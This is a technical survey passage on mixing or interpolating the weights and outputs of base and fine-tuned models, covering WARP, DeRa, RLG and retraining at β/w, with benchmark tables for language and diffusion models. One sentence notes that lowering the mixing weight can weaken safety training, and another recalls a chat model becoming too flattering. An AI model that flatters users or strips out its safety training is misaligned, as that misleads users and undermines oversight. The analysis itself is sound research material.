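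A base model and its fine-tuned version are a natural case for the hypothesis, since fine-tuning starts from the base model. But the hypothesis concerns whether the averaged network still works, not whether it matches a model trained at β/w. In the earlier three-response example, the exact geometric mixture at w = 0.5 has an expected reward of 0.76, slightly below the average of the two models' expected rewards, 0.78, so even a perfect β/w mixture can violate the inequality. The hypothesis also covers only positive averaging weights, so it doesn't support methods such as ExPO that extrapolate the parameters past the fine-tuned model.

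### WARP

*WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) applies a three-step method to Google's Gemma 7B that ends by interpolating from an RL-trained model back towards its base. The first step trains two or more models using RL, with a KL penalty against a moving average of each model's own parameters. The second merges the trained models into one. The third mixes the merged model's weights with the initial weights, using a coefficient w between 0 and 1. The paper calls this third step linear interpolation towards initialization, or LITI.

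The paper evaluates the mixtures by their reward and KL divergence from the supervised fine-tuned model. As w falls, divergence drops proportionally faster than reward. One would expect this near the base on any smooth path, and the ideal mixture described earlier behaves the same way.

A developer who wants a model closer to the base can also take an earlier checkpoint from the RL run. Ramé and colleagues found that interpolation gave a higher reward than these checkpoints at the same divergence from the base. Training longer and then using a smaller w also improved results at low divergence, which suggests that training past the desired point and interpolating back toward the base can be better than stopping early.

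Part of the interpolated models' advantage could come from merging, since they start from a merge of at least two runs while each training curve comes from one. Reward is also measured with the reward model used in training, which the paper warns is accurate only at low divergence. The curves don't test the β/w reading either, because they compare the interpolated models with earlier checkpoints rather than with models retrained at other KL coefficients, and because RL penalised divergence from a moving-average model rather than from the initial one.

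In WARP's merging step, two runs that differed only in the order of their prompts produced almost perpendicular Δs. The plain average of two perpendicular changes of equal length is only 71% as long as either one, so averaging two runs already pulls the model back towards the base. WARP instead merges them with spherical interpolation, which preserves the length. The result also suggests that much of Δ in any single run depends on chance details of that run. Interpolation towards the base can't remove only those parts, because it shrinks all of Δ by the same factor.

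### Interpolation between rounds of RLHF

WARP can also repeat its three steps, starting each new round from the previous round's mixture at w = 0.3. In side-by-side comparisons with Mixtral 8x7B, on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5, a single RL run with the moving-average penalty scored 0.07. WARP scored 0.13 after one round and 0.18 after three, then levelled off at 0.16 and 0.17. Each round requires several RL runs, so the gains take a lot of compute. WARP differs from the single run in several ways besides the interpolation, so these scores don't isolate the interpolation's effect.

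Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, 2025) compared interpolation with other ways to start a new round of RLHF. Their models were much smaller, with 410 million parameters in the language model and 70 million in the usual reward model. A separate reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judges and gave the "gold" score. In each of four rounds, they collected new preferences on the current model's responses, trained a new reward model and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. A round could start from the last fine-tuned model, the original supervised model, or a mixture of the last round's initial and final weights. They don't report the value of w for the mixture.

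Restarting from the supervised model was the most robust choice. Continuing from the last model was the worst. It over-optimised the reward again in the second round, and its average gold score then stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Interpolation improved steadily from round to round but did not catch up with restarting.

Interpolation also failed to rescue the most severely over-optimised runs. As with the training errors discussed earlier, a smaller w weakens a flaw but does not remove it, and the next round of RL can build on what remains. Distance from the supervised model also accumulates across rounds, because each round penalises divergence only from its own starting point. Interpolation did better with a 160-million-parameter reward model, and Wolf and colleagues suggest that it might match or overtake the restart given more rounds.

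### Reasoning models

RLVR gives a specific reason to move back towards the base. It usually raises pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt. But *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes evidence that the trained model often falls behind its base on pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, when k is large. Training concentrates the model on fewer kinds of solution, and mixing its weights with the base's might recover some of the lost variety. Most published tests, however, mix pairs of models other than a base and its RL-trained version.

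The closest comparison is in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026), which took an early and a late checkpoint from a single PPO run, at steps 50 and 275. Replacing nine of the late model's layers with the average of the two checkpoints raised pass@1 from 0.278 to 0.305 and raised a measure of how broadly the model covers possible solutions by 0.041. Mixing the logits during reasoning raised coverage by only 0.013. Weight mixing therefore came out ahead, the opposite of the Zephyr result, but the test had 100 problems and the confidence intervals overlap slightly. The weight mixture also changed only some layers, so the experiment doesn't isolate the difference between mixing weights and mixing logits. Drawing half of the 64 attempts from each checkpoint raised coverage the most, by 0.100, although single-attempt accuracy moved towards that of the early model.

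*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) mixed early and late checkpoints from supervised fine-tuning. At some values of w, the mixture had a higher pass@1 than the late checkpoint and a higher pass@k than the early one. It was also a better starting point for RL than either checkpoint. Merging can therefore do more than trade accuracy for variety, but the weight change rescaled here came from supervised training and may behave differently from one produced by RL.

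A larger group of experiments mixes a model that reasons at length with one that answers directly. *OckBench* (2025) merged the Thinking and Instruct versions of Qwen3-4B, with a weight of 0.6 on the Thinking model. Compared with the Thinking model alone, the merge shortened the average response from 27,238 tokens to 12,092 and lowered accuracy from 22.0% to 20.0%. The Instruct model alone scored 13.5%, so the merge kept about three quarters of the accuracy gain with less than half the tokens. Neither model is the other's base, and w here controls the style of reasoning more than the distance from a base model.

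The effect of w is uneven. *The Thinking Spectrum* (2025) found that accuracy and output length changed slowly at low weights on the thinking model and faster at higher ones. Some mixtures were both more accurate and shorter than the thinking model. Results also vary with model size, so a weight that suits one model is a poor guide for another. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes merges of 7-billion-parameter models that cut length by almost half with no loss of accuracy. The same approach worked poorly at 1.5 billion parameters, and a good balance was hard to find at 14 and 32 billion.

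### Choosing between outputs and weights

Weight mixing suits a service that uses one fixed w between 0 and 1, where the approximation is most accurate, and expects enough use for the saved computation to matter. Output mixing suits a service that changes w between users or prompts, though either method works if the fine-tuned model is a LoRA adapter. Output mixing is also safer above w = 1 and better for predicting the result of retraining at β/w. It is the only option when a pair of small models steers a larger one.

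One merge at w = 0.5 helps estimate how well the approximation will hold at w = 2. The second-order formula predicts that the gap between the merged model's logits and the mixed logits of the two models will be eight times as large at w = 2 as at w = 0.5, and opposite in sign. For small gaps, the KL divergence between the two methods' next-token distributions grows with the square of the gap, so a divergence of 0.001 per token at w = 0.5 suggests roughly 0.06 at w = 2. Higher-order terms can make the true value much larger.

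Developers can also search for a good w by mixing logits and then deploy a merged model. The best w may differ between the two methods, so developers should first test the merged model at a few nearby values.

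## Choosing the weight without retraining

A sweep over w starts from a single training run, so it can replace most of the runs developers would otherwise need to find a good KL coefficient. Manujith and colleagues needed about 336 GPU-hours to align Stable Diffusion XL at a single β. Zhu, Xie and colleagues cite an estimate that repeating DeepSeek-R1's training recipe on a model with only 1.5 billion parameters would take at least 70,000 A100 GPU-hours.

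### The procedure

1. Choose a quality measure other than the training reward, and a set of prompts that played no part in training.
2. Generate a response to every prompt at several values of w, including 0 and 1.
3. Score the responses, and estimate the mixture's KL divergence from the base model at each w.
4. Plot quality against divergence and pick a value of w.
5. Serve the mixture at that w, or train one new model at β/w.

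The training reward can't guide the choice in step 1, because in the ideal mixture it is always highest at the largest weight on the list. In a toy experiment by Liu and colleagues, where the reward depended only on length, summaries got worse as their reward rose. Step 1 needs a measure that can fall as the weight increases, such as human ratings, a judge model's scores or a benchmark for an ability that training did not target.

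One measure is rarely enough to choose w. Zhu, Zhang and Wang used their added-layer method to try a range of values of w on two models. They measured each mixture's win rate on Arena-Hard, which tests chat requests, and its accuracy on GSM8K, which tests grade-school mathematics.

| w | Qwen2.5 7B, chat | Qwen2.5 7B, maths | Llama 3.1 8B, chat | Llama 3.1 8B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3 | 82.2 | 3.6 | 57.0 |
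| 0.5 | 30.5 | 77.8 | 14.0 | 60.1 |
| 1 | 45.1 | 72.7 | 24.4 | 60.7 |
| 1.5 | 50.8 | 69.0 | 29.8 | 57.9 |
| 2 | 50.3 | 65.5 | 34.3 | 54.7 |

For Llama, w = 1 beats both smaller weights on both measures, so the choice is among weights of 1 and above. For Qwen, mathematics gets worse with each increase in the weight. A weight of 0.5 keeps 60% of the gain in chat with 47% of the loss in mathematics, and w = 2 is worse than w = 1.5 on both measures, though only slightly on chat. The two models responded differently despite having the same preference data and method, so a good weight for one model is a poor guide to the right weight for another.

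For step 3, DeRa already computes what the estimate needs. With n sampled responses, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(m_w\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_t\Big[\log m_w\big(y^{(i)}_t\mid s^{(i)}_t\big)-\log\pi_{\text{base}}\big(y^{(i)}_t\mid s^{(i)}_t\big)\Big],$$

where m_w is the next-token distribution that DeRa samples from, y_t is the token it drew at step t, and s_t is the prompt and the response up to that point. For an image model with a stochastic sampler, one adds up w²‖μ_ft − μ_base‖²/(2s²) over the denoising steps instead, where s² is the variance of the step. That sum, averaged over samples, is the divergence over the whole denoising path, an upper bound on the divergence between finished images.

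The measured divergence depends on the prompts. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports a divergence of 0.082 nats per token in DPO runs, measured on reference answers to a single extraction task, and notes that drift on other tasks may be larger. Prompts for the sweep should therefore resemble the ones the model will get in use. Whether the figure is per token or per response also matters, because changing w often changes response length.

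Divergence makes a better horizontal axis than w because it is comparable between models. Lambert describes much research on RLHF as a study of how to spend a "KL budget", and the plot shows how results change as more of that budget is used. Researchers normally draw such curves by training at many coefficients. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) did this for several algorithms on three datasets and fitted a quadratic curve to each set of results. Such curves are noisy because every point is a separate training run. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compared two RL algorithms this way, and most of the differences between the curves looked like noise. The eight DPO runs in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* differed only in their random seed but ended at divergences between 0.071 and 0.093. A sweep over w removes this noise because all its points share the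 same two models, but any quirk of the fine-tuned model's training run affects every point.

Sampling noise often makes neighbouring weights hard to tell apart. When a judge compares 1,000 pairs of responses, the win rate has a standard error of up to 1.6 percentage points. A sensible rule is to take the smallest w whose score is within the noise of the best, because a smaller w means less divergence and so puts fewer untested abilities at risk. The chosen weight then needs a second test on fresh prompts, since the winner of a noisy comparison tends to look better than it is.

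Manujith and colleagues outline an automatic search for w between 0 and 1. It fits a Gaussian process, a smooth curve with error bars, to the scores measured so far, then tries the weight with the largest expected improvement over the best score. Their demonstration maximises PickScore, which was trained on the same Pick-a-Pic collection of human preferences as their fine-tuned models, so it is not much of an independent test. Because w is a single number, a grid of about ten weights does nearly as well and also shows how the score changes across the whole range.

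### Summarisation models retrained at β/w

The sweep identifies a good coefficient for retraining only if the coefficients that work well for mixtures also work well for retrained models. Liu and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. They fine-tuned T5-Large, which has 770 million parameters, on example summaries, trained a second T5-Large as the reward model, and ran policy-gradient RL at β = 0.1. They then mixed the base and fine-tuned models at six weights from 0.5 to 10, and trained models at the matching coefficients, from 0.2 down to 0.01. They used PaLM 2, a much larger Google model, to compare pairs of summaries for 1,000 test posts. The summaries in each pair appeared in random order to cancel any preference for the first or second position.

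Mixtures and retrained models had similar win rates against both the base model and the model fine-tuned at β = 0.1, even at weights well above 1. Some weights above 1 beat the fine-tuned model, which suggested that β = 0.1 had kept it too close to the base model, and models retrained at smaller coefficients confirmed this. The gap in pairwise accuracy described earlier, which grew with w, indicates that mixtures and retrained models still assign different probabilities. To be useful for choosing a coefficient, however, the mixtures only have to rank the coefficients in roughly the same order as retraining would, and Liu and colleagues expected performance to be correlated rather than identical.

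They repeated the comparison with DPO, again at β = 0.1. The mixtures' performance again correlated with that of the retrained models, but this time the better weights were below 1, so training had restrained the model too weakly. The same β was apparently too large for policy-gradient RL and too small for DPO on the same task, so copying a coefficient from another project is risky even if the task is identical.

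This is decent evidence that the procedure works at a small scale. However, the judge was a language model that had to pick a winner from each pair, and two models can win equally often even if their summaries are rather different.

### Zephyr-7B, from sweep to retraining

The most complete example builds on the Zephyr-7B sweep described earlier, in which Liu and colleagues mixed a supervised model with one trained with DPO at β = 0.1. The logit mixtures scored about as high on MT-Bench at w = 1 as at any other weight, so a different β would have done little to raise that score.

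But the curve was flat near its top, so the score at w = 0.5 was close to the maximum. Liu and colleagues knew that preference training tends to damage mathematical ability, and guessed that a model closer to the base would chat almost as well and keep more of that ability. They retrained at 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The new model scored 7.23 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.37 for the original. The table shows its results on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six benchmarks.

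| Model | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (supervised) | 36.47 | 43.58 | 59.78 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 12.74 | 57.45 | 59.23 |
| DPO, β = 0.2 | 30.02 | 54.72 | 61.55 |

Doubling β avoided 73% of the loss on GSM8K and kept 80% of the gain on TruthfulQA. The higher average comes entirely from GSM8K. The original model averages 0.7 points higher on the other five benchmarks, so whether the new model is better depends on how much its users care about mathematics.

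The sweep located the flat part of the curve, and the retrained model's MT-Bench score supported this. The gain in mathematics, however, came from an informed guess. Liu and colleagues do not report a GSM8K score for the mixture at w = 0.5, so it is unclear whether that score would have predicted the gain. Adding GSM8K to the sweep would have answered this before any retraining, though it would have required a few thousand more responses. The result is also based on a single retraining run.

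### Newer comparisons

In image generation, the six retrained versions of Stable Diffusion XL from Manujith and colleagues can also be used to test whether sweeping w leads to a good choice of coefficient. Suppose a developer had only the model trained at β = 2000 and chose this way. On PickScore, the best mixture corresponds to β = 2000, and the best retrained model, at β = 1000, scores only 0.0001 higher. On HPS v2, both methods pick β = 2000. On CLIP, which measures how well an image fits its prompt, the mixtures corresponding to β = 2000 and 8000 tie for best, while the best retrained model is at β = 5000. Choosing either 2000 or 8000 lowers the score by about 0.001, compared with a range of 0.0135 between the best and worst retrained models. The choices are good on all three measures, but it would have been hard to choose badly, because the scores barely change between β = 1000 and 10,000.

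Choosing a weight is less reliable when w is above 1, where the mixture extrapolates beyond the fine-tuned model. The average PickScore error was 0.0049 across all 15 pairs of starting and target coefficients with w above 1, compared with 0.0004 for w below 1. The larger error exceeds the 0.0041 gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of the six retrained models, though weights as high as 20 inflate it. Most of the error came from mixtures scoring lower than retrained models, so a sweep above w = 1 can hide the benefit of a smaller β.

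The one training run should therefore use a β at the low end of the plausible range, so that the search is mostly interpolation. But if β is too low, the run may end in reward hacking that interpolation cannot fully remove. Manujith and colleagues tried to recover the β = 2000 model from three over-optimised ones. They measured how close they came with FID, which compares the statistics of two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more alike.

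| Over-optimised model | w | FID before mixing | FID after mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 250 | 0.125 | 73.0 | 50.7 |
| β = 500 | 0.25 | 61.6 | 47.1 |
| β = 750 | 0.375 | 50.0 | 48.4 |

All three mixtures end at about the same distance, which may be mostly noise. Even two batches of images from the same model have an FID above zero, and with 1,000 prompts it can be considerable. Manujith and colleagues don't report this baseline, so it is unclear how much of the damage is left.

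Zhu, Xie and colleagues report language-model results that allow a comparison they do not make themselves, between mixing and training at a lower β. Their DPO model based on Qwen2.5 7B has the same scores as a run they list at β = 0.01, so mixing it with its base at w = 2 should correspond to β = 0.005. They also trained a model at β = 0.005 with the same learning rate. AlpacaEval 2, like Arena-Hard, reports a win rate in percent, here corrected for response length.

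| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench, first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.01 | 25.2 | 45.5 | 8.21 |
| Mixture, w = 2 | 36.5 | 58.0 | 8.59 |
| DPO, β = 0.005 | 26.9 | 46.7 | 8.45 |

On Arena-Hard, the mixture gained 12.5 points, while the retrained model gained 1.2. This error is large and in the opposite direction from the one in Stable Diffusion XL. A developer who chose w = 2 from this sweep and then retrained at β/w would have lost most of the improvement.

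The likely reason is that DPO stopped far from its optimum. Let Δ be the gap between the log-ratios of the preferred and the rejected response. The DPO loss is −log σ(βΔ), where σ is the logistic function, and its slope is

$$\frac{d}{d\Delta}\big[-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)\big]=-\frac{\beta}{1+e^{\beta\Delta}}.$$

While βΔ is small, the slope is close to −β/2 for every pair of responses. Adam and similar optimisers cancel constant factors like this, so at first β doesn't affect how fast the model changes. It starts to matter when Δ approaches 1/β, which is 100 at β = 0.01 and 200 at β = 0.005. A short run with a low learning rate may end before then, in which case halving β will hardly change the result, while the mixture still doubles whatever change the run made.

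Two further runs fit this explanation. They used a learning rate ten times as high, which moves the model further from the base model, and the Arena-Hard score fell from 31.0 at β = 0.01 to 9.7 at β = 0.005. The learning rate and the length of training therefore affected the distance from the base model at least as much as β did, and β/w predicts little unless training comes close to its optimum.

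Neither these comparisons nor the one by Cheng and colleagues on Stable Diffusion 1.5 includes a large reasoning model trained with RLVR. The language models have at most about 8 billion parameters, and all the scores come from judge models or automatic benchmarks.

### Serving, retraining or distilling

Serving the mixture gives exactly the behaviour that the sweep measured. Retraining avoids running two models but takes another full training run. Manujith and colleagues estimate that replacing five training runs with a sweep saves 80% of the GPU-hours, assuming that the developer then serves the mixture. If the developer retrains once at the end instead, Stable Diffusion XL takes 672 GPU-hours rather than 1,680, a saving of 60%.

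Given the Qwen result, it seems wise to check a retrained model's divergence from the base on the prompts used in the sweep. If that divergence is very different from the mixture's, the retrained model does not match the mixture chosen in the sweep, and its training may need a different length or learning rate. Distilling the mixture, as in the DeepScaleR example, avoids this problem.

The route to β/w also matters. A developer who settled on w = 2 could train from the base model at β/2. Alternatively, one could run a second round at the original β, with the fine-tuned model as the new reference for the KL penalty. Each round at its optimum multiplies the reference's probabilities by e^(r/β), so after i rounds the total is

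$$\pi_i(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\,i\,r(y)/\beta},$$

which is the optimum for β/i. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared such resets with two alternatives, a small β from the start and a schedule that kept the original reference and used β/i in round i. The schedule has the same optimum as the resets in every round. It beat a fixed β but did not match the resets. The paper's explanation is that a fresh reference keeps the model near the region where the reward model gave good results in the previous round. Wolf and colleagues had the opposite experience with repeated rounds, where continuing from the last model was the worst option, although they trained a new reward model for every round. Neither result settles which route is better, but both show that models with the same optimum on paper can differ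 in practice.

Zhu, Xie and colleagues propose another low-compute search, which trains only the small added layer of InRa at each setting and then runs full DPO at the best one. Of the four combinations of β and learning rate they tested, the same one was best for both the added layer and full DPO, but some of the others ranked differently. At β = 0.01, the added layer did better with the higher learning rate and full DPO with the lower one.

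### A weight for each user or prompt

DeRa can use a different w for each request, even within one batch. Zhu, Zhang and Wang suggest letting users set w as they would temperature, arguing that the best strength of alignment varies with culture, ethics and personal taste. *Drift* (2025), which aims to adapt responses to individual users, describes emulated fine-tuning with a factor of 1/β in place of w.

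Setting w by task is the simplest case, because each task can have its own sweep. In the Qwen2.5 7B results above, a service that used w = 0 for mathematics and w = 1.5 for conversation would score 82.2% and 50.8% respectively, and no single weight achieves both. The service would need a classifier to tell the two tasks apart, but some requests, such as explaining a proof to a nervous student, involve both. There is little evidence on switching weights within a conversation. The main example is the earlier InRa test, where a lower weight on the second turn recovered some of the lost quality.

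Learning a weight for each user from feedback takes more data than most users provide. If someone prefers one weight to another 55% of the time, distinguishing that preference from chance with 95% confidence takes about 400 comparisons. Offering a few presets or letting users adjust the weight themselves is more realistic.

User feedback is also a proxy. Zhu, Xie and colleagues mention that OpenAI's GPT-4o became too flattering in April 2025, and present adjustable alignment as a way to rebalance such a model. Lowering w could reduce flattery that came from RL. But users who enjoy the flattery may raise w, and a system that learns w from their ratings would raise it automatically.

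Anyone who has both checkpoints can also weaken the effect of safety training by lowering w. A hosted service can prevent this by enforcing a minimum w, but a developer who has published both sets of weights cannot.

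## Going past the fine-tuned model in image generation

Jin and colleagues tested RLG on nine publicly available fine-tuned models. For each model, at least one weight above 1 scored higher than the fine-tuned model alone. Most of these gains were small compared with those from fine-tuning itself, and several scores fell at higher weights. The figures below come from the 2025 preprint. The abstract of the 2026 conference version repeats the claim that RLG consistently improves fine-tuned models.

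### Results on nine models

The experiments cover six kinds of task:

- Composition: the 553 prompts of the GenEval benchmark ask for particular objects, counts, colours and positions, and an object detector checks the images.
- Text rendering: software reads the text in each image and compares it with the text in the prompt.
- Inpainting: PrefPaint, an RL-trained model, fills in missing parts of an image, and the reward model released with it scores the result.
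- Personalised images: PatchDPO, trained on preferences between image patches, draws a given subject in new scenes. The score is the similarity to reference photos, according to a vision network called DINO.
- File size: RL trained two versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 to produce images with large or small JPEG files. The score is the file size divided by that of the base model's image.
- Human preferences: PickScore rates images from three models, each trained with a different algorithm.

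The last column of the table gives the improvement from w = 1 to the best weight, as a share of the improvement from w = 0 to w = 1.

| Task | w = 0 | w = 1 | Best score | Highest w tested | Extra gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composition (%) | 64.44 | 93.20 | 94.35 at 1.4 | 94.25 at 1.6 | 4% |
| Text accuracy (%) | 54.3 | 88.6 | 93.0 at 2.8 | 93.0 at 2.8 | 13% |
| Inpainting reward | 0.080 | 0.358 | 0.368 at 1.4 | 0.366 at 1.6 | 4% |
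| Subject similarity | 0.692 | 0.724 | 0.730 at 1.2 | 0.730 at 1.8 | 19% |
| Large files | 1.00 | 1.35 | 1.43 at 1.6 | 1.37 at 3.0 | 23% |
| Small files | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.17 at 2.2 | 0.17 at 2.2 | 51% |
| PickScore, SD 1.5 with DPO | 20.03 | 20.39 | 20.56 at 2.4 | 20.56 at 2.4 | 47% |
| PickScore, SDXL with SPO | 21.66 | 22.69 | 22.71 at 1.2 | 22.71 at 1.4 | 2% |
| PickScore, SD 3.5 Medium with GRPO | 21.75 | 23.29 | 23.59 at 2.6 | 23.56 at 2.8 | 19% |

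SPO, or step-wise preference optimisation, is a relative of DPO that compares images at individual denoising steps.

Among the three preference-tuned models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 had the smallest gain from fine-tuning and the largest relative gain from extrapolation. This would make sense if DPO training had stopped early or kept the model too close to its base. The comparison with SDXL is less informative because its mixing weights went no higher than 1.4.

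On GenEval, the gain at w = 1.4 came mainly from colours, counting and matching colours to objects, which each improved by about two points. The reported percentages are consistent with four images per prompt, or 2,212 in total, so the gain amounts to about 26 more correct images. If the images were independent, each overall score would have a standard error of about half a point, and chance could produce a difference of 1.15 points. The fine-tuned model already scored near the maximum, leaving little room to improve.

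The gain in text rendering is more convincing, because accuracy rose at each of the four weights above 1. Accuracy here is one minus the ratio of single-character edits needed to correct the text to the text's length, so an image that reads "STQP" instead of "STOP" scores 75%. Raising w from 1 to 2.8 cut errors by 39% on this measure.

Jin and colleagues say this gain came without much impact on the aesthetic score, but that seems too generous. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 34.3 points and lowered the aesthetic score by 0.20. Extrapolation lowered the aesthetic score by another 0.20 but raised accuracy by only 4.4 points, so the aesthetic loss per point of accuracy was almost eight times as large. A weight of 1.6 may be the better choice for anyone who cares about both measures, since it gives 91.0% accuracy with a further aesthetic loss of only 0.07.

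Below w = 1, the effect of changing w depends on the task. At w = 0.6, the text model keeps 86% of its accuracy gain and 75% of its aesthetic loss. File size changes more nearly in proportion to w. At w = 0.4, it is 40% of the way from the base model's value to the fine-tuned model's for the large-file model and 45% for the small-file model. At w = 0.6, these figures are 63% and 65%.

### Preference scores on Stable Diffusion 3.5

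The fine-tuned model is Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained with GRPO, using PickScore as the reward. ImageReward and the aesthetic score were not used in training, so they are a partial check on whether the images improved more generally. "Wins" in the table is the percentage of images that scored higher than those of the fine-tuned model.

| w | PickScore | Wins | ImageReward | Wins | Aesthetic | Wins |
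|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.29 | – | 1.40 | – | 6.45 | – |
| 1.2 | 23.36 | 60.25 | 1.41 | 53.42 | 6.48 | 57.96 |
| 1.4 | 23.48 | 74.95 | 1.40 | 54.44 | 6.54 | 69.29 |
| 1.8 | 23.56 | 76.27 | 1.41 | 54.25 | 6.60 | 75.24 |
| 2.2 | 23.58 | 73.68 | 1.39 | 53.56 | 6.64 | 77.39 |
| 2.4 | 23.58 | 72.80 | 1.39 | 51.66 | 6.66 | 79.10 |

The main result is a 74.95% win rate on PickScore at w = 1.4, without a similar gain in ImageReward. ImageReward hardly changed at that weight, and at w = 2.8 its average was 1.36, lower than the fine-tuned model's. The ImageReward win rate against the base model also fell, from 82.71% at w = 1 to 77.54% at w = 2.4.

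The aesthetic score kept rising up to w = 2.6, but *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) points out that this score ignores the prompt. An image could therefore score higher while following the prompt less closely.

The averages and the win rates are highest at different weights. Between w = 1.8 and w = 2.4, the average PickScore rose by 0.02, while its win rate over w = 1 fell by 3.5 percentage points. More images scored worse than the fine-tuned model's, but larger gains on other images raised the average. The percentages are consistent with 2,048 comparisons, which would give each win rate a standard error of about one point, so the fall is probably real. For someone who wants most images to improve, a weight near 1.8 is a better choice, even though the average peaks at 2.6.

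On Stable Diffusion 1.5, by contrast, all three scores rose. From w = 1 to w = 2.4, the average ImageReward went from 0.20 to 0.32, and at w = 2.4 the images beat the fine-tuned model's on ImageReward in 57.08% of comparisons. The SDXL results were weaker. At w = 1.4, the images won 62.99% of comparisons on aesthetic score, but about 54% on both ImageReward and PickScore.

### Where the scores turned

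The large-file model has the clearest turning point. Its file-size ratio rose from 1.35 at w = 1 to 1.43 at w = 1.6, then dropped to 1.37 at w = 3. RL rewarded file size directly, with no learned scorer in between, so the training reward itself fell. Neither reward hacking nor a larger weight in the ideal mixture would lower that reward, so unless the drop is random variation, the actual mixture differs from the ideal one. Incomplete training, the noise mismatch and coarse sampling could each cause this difference, and the experiments do not distinguish between them. Each average comes from only 180 images, and the preprint gives no error bars.

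The declines in inpainting and PickScore are also declines in a training reward, but they are tiny. RL did not optimise ImageReward for the PickScore-trained model or the aesthetic score for the text model, so both could fall even if the mixture were exact.

Some curves flatten because the score has a limit. Text accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and even a nearly blank JPEG takes up some space, which may be why the small-file model stopped improving at 0.17. PickScore has no obvious limit, yet it rose by 1.54 from w = 0 to w = 1 and by only 0.28 from w = 1 to w = 2. In the ideal mixture, expected reward grows with w at a rate proportional to the reward's variance. For that to explain the slowdown, the variance of PickScore among images for the same prompt would have to be, on average, less than a fifth as large over the second interval as over the first. Measuring that variance at a few weights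 would show whether the flattening is what the theory predicts or a sign that the actual mixture departs from the ideal one.

### What a fair comparison needs

For five of the tasks, the main score is the same as, or close to, the reward used in RL training. GRPO trained the three versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 using composition checks, text checks and PickScore, and the same kinds of check then evaluated the mixtures. A rise in these scores shows that w controls the trained reward, as intended, but is weak evidence that people would prefer the images. All the preference results came from automated scorers. The scores for personalised images have a related weakness, because similarity to the reference photos also rises if the model copies them more literally, and neither of the two reported scores measures whether the image follows the prompt.

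Jin and colleagues compared weights on the same measures they used to report the gains, and did not report retesting the chosen weights on new prompts. This omission matters most for composition and inpainting, where the differences are small.

RLG also used more computation, because each of its steps runs two networks. With the same budget, the fine-tuned model could take 40 steps instead of 20, which might improve its images. It could also generate two images per prompt and keep the one with the higher PickScore. By symmetry, the better of two images beats a third from the same model two thirds of the time. RLG's best PickScore win rates were 76% on Stable Diffusion 3.5, 62% on version 1.5 and 55% on SDXL, so it exceeded that rate only on Stable Diffusion 3.5. However, selection favours images that the scorer overrates, and it needs the scorer at inference.

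More sampling steps could also change how RLG performs at high w. Extrapolation makes the mixed velocity differ more from either model's, and sampling with large steps may not follow it accurately. The turning points found at 20 steps may therefore be different at 40 or 100.

The preprint used nine ready-made models, and its largest gap is the lack of any comparison with a longer RL run or one at a lower β. In the SDXL comparison by Manujith and colleagues, the mixture at w = 2 scored lower on PickScore than a model retrained at half the coefficient, which suggests that retraining could match or beat some of the preprint's results. Testing this would require evaluating the retrained models with the same held-out scores, a measure of variety and human judges, using several training runs per setting.

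### Better training as an alternative

Text rendering allows a rough comparison with newer RL methods on the same base model. *GuidanceNFT* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds on DiffusionNFT (NFT), which generates images, adds noise to them again, and trains the model towards those with high rewards and away from those with low ones. NFT normally trains without prompt guidance. GuidanceNFT adapts it to images generated with guidance by training a second predictor to correct a reference velocity that guidance would otherwise make inaccurate.

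The table shows models trained for text accuracy on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with and without prompt guidance at a scale of 4.

| Model | Text accuracy (%) | GenEval (%) | PickScore | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, guidance | 53.2 | 63.6 | 22.38 | 5.25 |
| NFT, no guidance | 97.1 | 3.5 | 19.61 | 4.21 |
| NFT, guidance | 23.5 | 26.5 | 20.21 | 4.60 |
| GuidanceNFT, guidance | 97.4 | 48.8 | 21.83 | 5.12 |

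The base model's text accuracy in the GuidanceNFT test is close to the 54.3% in the RLG experiments, so the two tests are probably comparable. GuidanceNFT reaches 97.4%, compared with 93.0% for RLG at w = 2.8, and its aesthetic score drops by 0.13 rather than 0.40. RLG's best text result is therefore well below what RL can achieve on this model, although GuidanceNFT, unlike RLG, needs a new training run.

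Training that reaches a higher reward can also do more damage to other abilities. NFT without guidance renders the words almost perfectly but often leaves out the rest of the scene, so its GenEval score drops sharply. Even GuidanceNFT loses 15 points on GenEval, a side effect that the RLG text experiment did not measure. The newer training is also not always better. When GenEval itself was the training reward, GuidanceNFT scored 87.7% on it, below the 93.2% of the GRPO model that Jin and colleagues started from.

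The NFT results also complicate the use of RLG on newer models. Adding guidance after training cut text accuracy from 97.1% to 23.5%, because the method had fine-tuned the model for unguided generation. The GRPO models in the RLG experiments were trained with guidance, so keeping it on was reasonable. With guidance on, an NFT model would already perform badly at w = 1, where RLG uses the fine-tuned model alone. Turning guidance off for both models avoids this, but makes the base model much weaker, with a PickScore of 20.69 instead of 22.38. Part of the difference between the two models would then be improvement that guidance normally supplies, and raising w would amplify that part too.

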